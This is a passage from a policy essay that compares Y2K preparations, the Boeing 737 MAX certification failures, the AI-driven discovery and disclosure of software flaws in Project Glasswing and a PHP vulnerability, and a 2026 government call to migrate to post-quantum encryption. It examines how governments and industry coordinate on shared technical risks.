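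The Center also questioned the value of secrecy. Many organisations kept detailed readiness databases private because they feared lawsuits or security breaches, or regarded the data as proprietary. Test results for particular medical devices helped the people who could see them, but private information about whole organisations, such as airports, was usually no better than public information and sometimes less accurate.

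### Repair and government coordination

Nobody measured readiness the same way across countries. The Senate committee admitted that little was known about how automated other countries' power and telephone systems were. A fair test would compare organisations that had similar systems and the same suppliers but prepared differently.

Anderson found that his local water company was spending about £30 million on Y2K, while a similar company in northern England was spending about 1% of that. He doubted that their systems differed enough to justify the gap. The Senate committee's list of British failures includes no water companies. If the systems were alike, the local company probably spent far too much, although both companies may have relied on the same patches from suppliers.

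The country comparison gives good reason to doubt that every country needed an early and expensive national programme, but it does not show that the world could have skipped the repairs. Italy's experience counts against the strongest claim for cooperation only if its suppliers would have repaired their products without organised pressure from governments and industry bodies. Many probably would have, to keep customers and avoid lawsuits, but nobody knows how many.

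The best evidence that repairs were needed comes from tests of particular systems. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that large organisations had to repair critical systems that relied on correct dates. He mainly objects that schools, small firms and offices without such systems received the same advice, including to check the microwave oven. Thomas accepts that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat to some extent. He and Quiggin disagree more about how much of the total spending went on systems that needed repair than about which systems those were.

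There is much less evidence that governments had to coordinate the work. Banks and card networks had strong reasons of their own to act. Governments probably helped most by telling late starters quickly what to fix and what to ignore, which could save money even where it prevented no failures. Governments could have learned more by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and recording what happened. Australia's only official account of its A$12 billion effort was a 17-page report that did not try to compare the costs with the benefits.

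## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification shared with the manufacturer

The Y2K evidence is mostly about whether governments and firms had to cooperate, while the Boeing 737 MAX case is about whether cooperation is enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing spent almost five years certifying this updated version of a 1967 airliner, and Boeing employees made many of the safety findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. By March 2019, two 737 MAX airliners had crashed, killing 346 people.

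### Why the FAA delegates

An American manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for use in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. The law lets the FAA delegate part of this work to qualified people outside government, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Under the current scheme, which took full effect in 2009, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own staff to act for the FAA. During the MAX programme, members of Boeing's unit were called authorised representatives, and Boeing still paid their salaries. They compared designs and test results with the FAA's rules and could find on the FAA's behalf that a system complied.

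A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA has far too few engineers to do all the certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that supervised it, only 24 of them engineers. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and some of these staff were new to the work.

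The FAA was supposed to delegate approval of familiar, low-risk designs to manufacturers and review anything new or critical to safety itself. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). A share that high was not unusual. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, so the share alone cannot explain what went wrong with the MAX.

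### MCAS and its single sensor

To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing fitted the 737 with larger, more efficient engines, which changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

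The aircraft had two sensors on the sides of the fuselage that measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one, so it responded to a false reading as if it were correct. If Boeing had used both, the software could have compared the readings and shut itself off when they disagreed.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Flight tests then revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed. The tail has less effect at low speed, so the stabiliser had to move further, and the limit for a single activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. FAA (2021) later listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

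Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. It relied on pilots to recognise and stop a malfunction, and federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the unwanted movement would reach about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten.

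### What the FAA was told

Some FAA staff may have attended briefings on MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that they could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which sensors the system used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update several of these documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It also split the description of MCAS among several documents, many of them revised from those for an earlier 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

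Some of this was deliberate. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative agreed, and the House committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA. Boeing had a large financial interest in keeping training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, and Southwest had placed firm orders for 200.

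In March 2016, hours after the managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Communication inside Boeing was also poor. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers, later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

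One of Boeing's authorised representatives asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, and in June 2016, after a test flight, one raised concerns about false readings. Colleagues discounted those concerns, and the FAA did not hear about them. At least four representatives knew of the ten-second simulator result and did not report it. The committee acknowledged that some of these omissions did not break FAA rules, and Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result.

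Boeing's procedures made it hard for representatives to speak to the FAA. They first had to try to settle a question within the unit. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand an accepted way of showing compliance, and they had to submit a summary of the conversation afterward. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

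### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention that they had cut the power. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

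An alert was supposed to warn MAX pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorised representative agreed that the repair could wait until 2020.

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS had activated four times. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. There is reason to doubt the FAA's usual process for assessing risk as well as the people who followed it. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found the agency's steps after the accidents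 consistent with that process, according to HSToday, a security news site.

### Capture or too few engineers

The House committee blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It reported that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787 airliner's lightning protection. In a draft survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety. Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is harsher than that of the other inquiries. But they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails.

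The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more weight on a shortage of experienced FAA engineers and on barriers between them and Boeing's representatives. It said that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. The FAA had first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it. The team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

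The inspector general's February 2021 audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft, according to the aviation news site AVweb. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that this gap contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the auditors still thought "much work remains".

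The two explanations, capture and ignorance, call for different remedies. Hiring engineers does little good if managers overrule them, and an independent office can still miss a fault if it has only two people for each programme. Short staffing cannot explain why managers overruled experts on the rudder cables. With MCAS, however, the main problem was that the FAA's experts lacked the facts they needed to object. Capture may help explain why the agency was comfortable delegating so much, but ignorance better explains how the MCAS fault got through.

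The MAX case was partly a failure to cooperate, since Boeing withheld information and full disclosure might well have prevented both crashes. But it also suggests that formal cooperation is not always enough. The FAA and Boeing had the kind of partnership that governments set up when they want to cooperate with industry, and that partnership contributed to the failure. Several of the representatives who were supposed to act for the FAA inside Boeing knew about the danger, and the FAA had given up much of the work through which it might have discovered the danger itself.

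### Aviation's safety record and shared incident data

Delegation also has a long record of success, and most aviation authorities around the world use it. American airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year between 2010 and 2018 and had one passenger death. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record. However, good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to this record, and most airliners flying in those years had been certified before the current scheme took full effect.

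Some of the credit belongs to a different form of cooperation, the confidential reporting of mistakes and hazards. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier and told their own company, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Like the 1998 Y2K law, the system gets people to disclose more by making it less likely that an admission will be used against them.

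Since the late 1990s, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team has brought together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. Its members study accident and incident data, agree on the most promising safety measures and adopt them voluntarily. The team reported that the risk of death on US airlines fell by 83% in its first decade. However, the team was assessing its own work, and some improvements, such as better warnings of high ground, would probably have spread without it.

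Unlike an authorised representative at Boeing, a pilot can report to NASA without an employer's approval and usually without putting a large aircraft order at risk. But incident reports cannot replace certification, because they begin only once an aircraft is in service. They also depend on what the crew writes down, and the Lion Air log of 28 October left out the most useful fact.

### The 2020 reform

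Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Four conditions help a regulator find faults when it shares work with a manufacturer, and the table compares the MAX programme with the post-crash rules on each.

| Condition | During MAX certification | After the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expertise | 24 FAA engineers oversaw a unit of about 1,500 people | The FAA must check assumptions about pilot behaviour before it delegates critical design features |
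| Duty to report changes | Boeing could keep important test results to itself | Manufacturers must disclose how automatic flight controls work and can fail, or face penalties |
| Protection for dissenting staff | Representatives usually had to raise concerns within Boeing first | Representatives may speak directly to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties |
| Power to refuse approval | The FAA had this power but lacked the facts to use it | The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new MAX |

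The duty to report would probably have made the most difference in the case of MCAS, because the FAA could not question a redesign it did not know about. A regulator also needs engineers who can understand what a manufacturer discloses and must be willing to delay a valuable product. Outside reviewers of nuclear plants and AI models may find faults, but they often have no power to stop the operator or developer.

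In January 2024, a fuselage panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. Because this was a production fault, it provides little evidence about whether the certification reform worked. In February, an expert group required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to reduce pressure on representatives, but warned that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings.

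The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025, it also let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This lets the FAA check Boeing's staff against its own inspectors, and if its inspectors regularly found more faults, it would have good reason to take the work back.

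## Software flaws found by AI: Project Glasswing and the PHP repair

The FAA could not question the redesign of MCAS because Boeing had kept the facts to itself. Open-source software has almost the opposite problem, because anyone can search its code for flaws, including criminals and foreign intelligence services. A person who finds a serious flaw therefore has to tell those who can repair it without telling those who would exploit it. In 2026, researchers using AI began to find such flaws much faster than people could repair them.

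### How an embargo works

The usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software and publishes it only when a fix is ready. The maintainers may give early notice to some of the organisations that distribute the software or run it for customers, so that they can prepare. These organisations agree to keep the flaw secret for a period called an embargo.

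According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report by the American AI company Anthropic, the finder of a software flaw conventionally publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic's rival OpenAI set no fixed deadline in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take longer to repair. A deadline pressures a maintainer who would rather ignore a report, but it can also expose users if the maintainer is overworked.

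Participants use the Traffic Light Protocol to label how widely a message may be shared. Red limits it to named recipients, amber to an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, and green to a trusted community, while clear allows anyone to see it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that the protocol has no legal force. People have broken embargoes before. In 2014, a few companies that had early notice of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, advertised that they were already safe while the distributors of the Linux operating system were still unprepared. In 2018, a six-month embargo on two processor flaws broke down six days early.

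Participants are also supposed to release their fixes at the same time, because a fix can reveal the flaw. Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites, points out in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that attackers compare the repaired program with the old one to see what changed, often within hours.

An embargo is a weakest-link good, since one careless member can end the secrecy for everyone. If 50 organisations know about a flaw and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 100 organisations, it falls to 37%. Telling more organisations lets more of them prepare, but also makes attackers more likely to learn of the flaw before the fix is ready.

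### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The partners, including Cloudflare, Cisco and Oracle, build and maintain software that many other organisations depend on.

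Governments had a limited role in the first weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic planned to work with the United States and its allies to add partners. In its May progress report, Anthropic announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers handle bug reports, but did not explain who paid for the Glasswing partners' use of the model.

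After a month, most of the partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and the total had passed 10,000. Anthropic attributes this total to the partners alone in one place and to the partners and itself in another. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic did not describe any outside check of the total, and it withheld most of the details because many of the flaws were still unrepaired.

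Anthropic kept a separate count for open-source software. It used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects and published figures for what happened to the flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity:

| Serious open-source flaws, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
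| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a few itself. The assessors reproduced each flaw and reassessed its severity. Anthropic then checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a detailed report for the maintainers. About 9% of the flaws were not real, and only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. Some maintainers asked for reports without this check, and Anthropic sent 1,129, including some of the 530 serious ones in the table.

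The count is larger when it includes flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's public tally for 22 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or about 6%. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, noted that "disclosed" here meant reported to the maintainers, not made public.

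The 6% figure is not a failure rate, because most of the reports were less than 90 days old and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to the load on overworked maintainers, and that several had asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A project that received six reports, close to the average, would need 12 weeks to fix them one at a time at that pace, almost the whole 90 days. Meanwhile, its maintainers would have to sort through the many worthless AI-generated reports that other people were sending them.

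Companies could fix their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said open-source repairs were slower in large part because they usually depend on volunteers and have to go through coordinated disclosure.

### The wave of patches

A repaired flaw remains dangerous until users install the patch. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, warned organisations to expect a wave of patches. Microsoft's monthly release fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September, about ten times the normal number, and more than 1,400 in October, according to Hackaday. Microsoft attributed the increase to bug hunting with AI.

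Few organisations can test and install that many patches at once, so they have to choose which to install first. Hackaday suggested starting with the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. By late October, the list included only 26 of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft had fixed in 2026. That is far more manageable, but a flaw is added only after somebody has exploited it. AI tools are cutting the time from published details to a working attack to hours, so the list could come too late for the first victims.

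### A PHP fault left open since 2024

PHP is an open-source programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, including every site built with WordPress. A nonprofit foundation that relies on donations and grants supports its development. Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's director, told Reuters that she was its only full-time employee and that it had 14 contractors, most of them part-time (The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*).

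Public money helped reveal the problem. In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the first outside security audit of PHP in more than a decade (PHP Architect, *PHP Security in 2025*, 2025). The budget covered two months of work on only the most critical parts of the code (PHP Foundation, *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, 2025). Around the time of the audit, a developer noticed signs that PHP could behave incorrectly when it ran out of memory.

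The maintainers did not fix it for two years. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the foundation's explanation. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking existing programs or creating new weaknesses. Nobody knew of a way to take over a server through the fault, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had many other duties. Work on a fix repeatedly started and stopped.

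In 2026 the foundation enlarged its security team and began checking PHP with AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Calif, a small security firm, started an audit at the foundation's request on 30 July using OpenAI's tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 11 August, a Calif researcher showed that attackers could exploit the old fault, and OpenAI staff reported the same cause that day. The security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September, according to the foundation's statement as summarised in ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

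The repair became the security team's top priority on 11 August, but it still took two months because it required major changes to the core of PHP. The foundation had hesitated partly because it did not know how dangerous the fault was, which researchers with AI tools determined in two weeks. Tom's Hardware suggests the flaws may have been effectively harmless until AI made them exploitable. Even if so, attackers would soon have had similar tools, and the foundation could not count on being told about the flaws before attackers found them.

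The group that knew about the flaws grew in stages. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (2026) describes this procedure, which OpenAI later proposed as a model for other cases. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix. They then give a head start to organisations that protect many others, such as distributors and hosting companies. Next they bring in governments, which for PHP included two White House offices, the federal cybersecurity agency and authorities in other countries. The maintainers tell a wider group shortly before release, and afterwards everyone involved helps users install the patch.

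### The broken embargo

The PHP project planned to release the fix on 22 October, but information about the flaw leaked two days earlier. The PHP Foundation gave its account in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), and Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) lists the times the foundation gave. The table adds two observations by Amazon, which runs decoy servers to record attacks. Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026) quotes Amazon's statement.

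| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on a forum and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project warns users and moves the release to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its demonstration attack |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the earliest of several attack programs that day |
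| 21 October, 07:41 | The security firm Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix |

One of the first leaks came from a self-employed consultant who had no connection to the repair and wanted to warn other PHP users. He later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, his contact had told him there was no embargo, and her contact had told her the same. A voluntary embargo depends on everyone who shares the news also saying that it must be kept secret, and someone in this chain had not. Within hours, a researcher published what he claimed were full details and two sample attacks, according to iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026).

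Chainguard's release caused the most anger. Like other distributors, the company had received the patch in advance, but it published the patch more than six hours before the agreed time. The foundation accused it of ignoring weeks of joint work and of letting attackers study the repair while other users were still waiting for it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but defended breaking the embargo because he had seen signs that attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws. Others involved disputed his evidence, and he conceded that the threshold for such a decision was a "grey zone", according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*. He noted that Chainguard had made the fix available to everybody, not only its customers, and had told the group immediately afterwards.

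Amazon's observations partly support Lorenc. The company concluded that the attempt on 17 October probably came from a malicious actor, but did not know how that person had learned of the flaws. If attackers already had the details, continued secrecy mostly kept them from defenders. But a single attempt on a decoy does not show that anyone had a working attack, and Barron told Reuters that the foundation had no evidence of successful attacks before the disclosure. Lorenc could have taken his evidence to the maintainers and asked them to release the fix to everyone at once. OpenAI's procedure says that participants should reconsider the timetable after a leak or an attack, but it would help to settle in advance who decides and how quickly.

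Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement. It counted tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

### Few break-ins and many unpatched servers

Security agencies in several countries advised organisations that could not install the patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline for a time, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own advice about the flaws. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, appealed on social media for everyone to act that night.

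The attacks did much less damage than people had feared. By 22 October, the risk analysis company Dataminr had seen only scanning and failed attacks (Adam and Volz, *What is PHP?*, 2026). The first reported break-ins began the next day. The security firm Dream claimed that Chinese hackers had breached 25 servers, mainly by attacking outdated firewalls (TechRadar, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, 2026). Three weeks after the patch, there were only a handful of confirmed cases, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown.

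As with Y2K, the small amount of damage does not prove that the response worked, but here there is some evidence of why the damage was small. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports figures from the internet scanning company Censys showing that more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched in November. If the patch had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into many of those servers. A better explanation is that the flaws were hard to exploit. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) found that most public attack programs did not work reliably on real systems, because servers routinely randomize where they store code in memory. Filters like Cloudflare's may also have helped. This protection may not last, because attackers can improve their tools while the servers stay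 unpatched.

Nobody knows how many servers were at risk. Censys put the number above 50 million. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, by the web security company Akamai, cites estimates ranging from about two million to more than five million. These estimates presumably count different things.

Similar problems soon followed. On 17 November, Calif published a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, earlier than planned because the details had leaked. Java's maintainers released fixes that afternoon, according to Hackaday. Two days later, the PHP project fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, although attackers could use them only against unusual setups (Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

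### Who chose the organisations with early access

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations could use a model that nobody else had to search for flaws in their software. A partner could repair its products months before a competitor knew what to look for. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in large software companies and banks that might buy its services. A hospital network or a small country's tax office might have had more to lose from an attack than some partners, but there was no public process for applying.

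Anthropic defends limiting access to the model by arguing that a partner's fix protects everyone who uses that partner's products, so a few well-chosen partners can help billions of people. It also expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, which made it urgent to start with the most important software. Releasing the model to everyone at once would also have given it to attackers. These are good reasons to limit access, but they do not explain why a private company should make that choice alone.

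OpenAI similarly controlled access to its models. Calif found the PHP flaws with a publicly known model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but developed the demonstration attacks with an unreleased one (DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*). But in the PHP case, the foundation had asked for the audit. Under OpenAI's procedure, the maintainers also make the final decision on who hears about a flaw. They should consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret.

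AI developers could publish criteria like these for access to their models and let governments or an independent panel review the choices. That would make the selection fairer without making the group larger. But the process would take time, and Anthropic believed it had only a short head start.

### Money, priorities and duties to patch

Private coordination was enough to repair PHP. AI companies, security firms and a tiny foundation kept very serious flaws secret for about two months, and the Linux distributors had the patches before the release. A government in charge probably would not have kept the secret for longer. Several governments already knew about the flaws when the leak happened, and legal penalties for breaking the embargo would have had little effect on a consultant who did not know about it.

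The case for government involvement is strongest in funding. Maintaining PHP is a free-rider problem, because every company that uses it benefits no matter who pays. Barron called PHP "incredibly under-funded", and the foundation asked companies and governments for steady support. Public money paid for the German audit to look for faults, but the foundation still lacked enough experienced developers to agree on a repair and carry it out. The number of proposed changes to PHP has since nearly doubled in a year, and the number of contributors has not kept up. As AI makes faults easier to find, a government that pays only for more audits will mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired faults.

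Governments could also help decide which flaws to fix first. Maintainers and system owners now get far more reports and patches than they can handle, and no single company can see which flaws matter most to a whole country. The list of flaws that attackers are already using is a start. A public body could also tell AI developers which open-source projects hospitals, power companies and banks depend on, and match the pace of reports to the number of people available to fix the flaws. The President's Council did something similar in 1999 when it told organizations that had started Y2K repairs late which equipment they could ignore.

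A duty to patch would address the installation of repairs, which private coordination left largely undone. Georgios Smaragdakis, a professor of cybersecurity at Delft University of Technology, estimates that 60% to 70% of PHP servers run versions too old to receive regular security updates. Their owners may need to upgrade before they can patch, and upgrading can break older applications. The PHP project took the unusual step of providing basic repairs for three unsupported versions, according to its *News Archive* (2026), but server owners still had to install them.

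Many owners do not know they have anything to install. Patrick Jordens, of the security firm The Trusted Third Party, pointed out that people buy a website or an online shop, not PHP (IO+'s *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies* (2026)). A law that fined every small shop with an old server would punish many people who could not have acted. In October, for example, customers on shared hosting had to wait for their provider. It would make more sense to make hosting companies and software suppliers responsible for updates, because they know what they run and can update thousands of sites at once.

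OpenAI has asked whether governments should go further and use a flaw to get into and patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. This could reach abandoned servers, where fines would have no effect. But it would mean breaking into working systems, and a faulty patch could shut down the service it was meant to protect.

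## The December 2026 call to replace current encryption

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies urged organisations to replace much of the encryption that protects the internet because AI companies had found weaknesses in some of it. The agencies did not reveal which encryption was affected or how serious the weaknesses were, whereas the PHP fault was already public when governments told people to patch it. Eight large technology companies backed the call that night.

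### What the agencies and companies disclosed

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government secrets and breaks foreign codes, told the people who own, run or supply national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These encryption and signature methods are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The NSA described the AI companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat", according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

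A second statement, from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber director, was calmer. After consulting the companies, they judged that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. That wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then declared that they "strongly support" the guidance. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details. When someone asked which systems were at risk, he advised them to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*). RSA and elliptic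 curve cryptography are the two main methods in use today.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic released a joint statement with more information. The table compares what was public by 6 December with what the companies and agencies had withheld.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Where do they lie? | In the mathematics behind some current cryptography |
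| Which methods do they affect? | Withheld, apart from Prince's hint |
| Do they affect the US post-quantum standards? | No |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | Withheld |
| How much would an attack cost? | Withheld |
| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months", with exact dates withheld |

### Public-key encryption and its replacement

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, even if others are listening. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, the owner of a website multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result, but keeps the primes secret. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can read it. Small primes would be useless, because any computer can quickly work out that 3,233 is 53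 × 61. A typical RSA number has 617 digits, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find its two primes. Elliptic curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys.

The same mathematics is used for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update came from its supposed sender.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but people trust that they are because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve both, but existing machines are too small.

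In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, published three replacements. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which Leiden University (2026) describes as regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a pencil mark is easy on a flat sheet of graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions the best known methods take impossibly long. SLH-DSA instead uses hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint.

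Switching encryption only after an attack would be too late to protect many secrets. A spy agency can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once it can break the encryption. Upgrading later won't protect those copies. The NSA says adversaries are already copying and storing messages for this purpose. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent in this respect, because a forger can do harm only after the signature method is broken, and only to systems that still accept the old signatures. However, some devices check signatures in hardware, so their owners may have to replace the whole device.

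### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this timing problem as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to migrate, and z the years until somebody can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable while it must still be secret.

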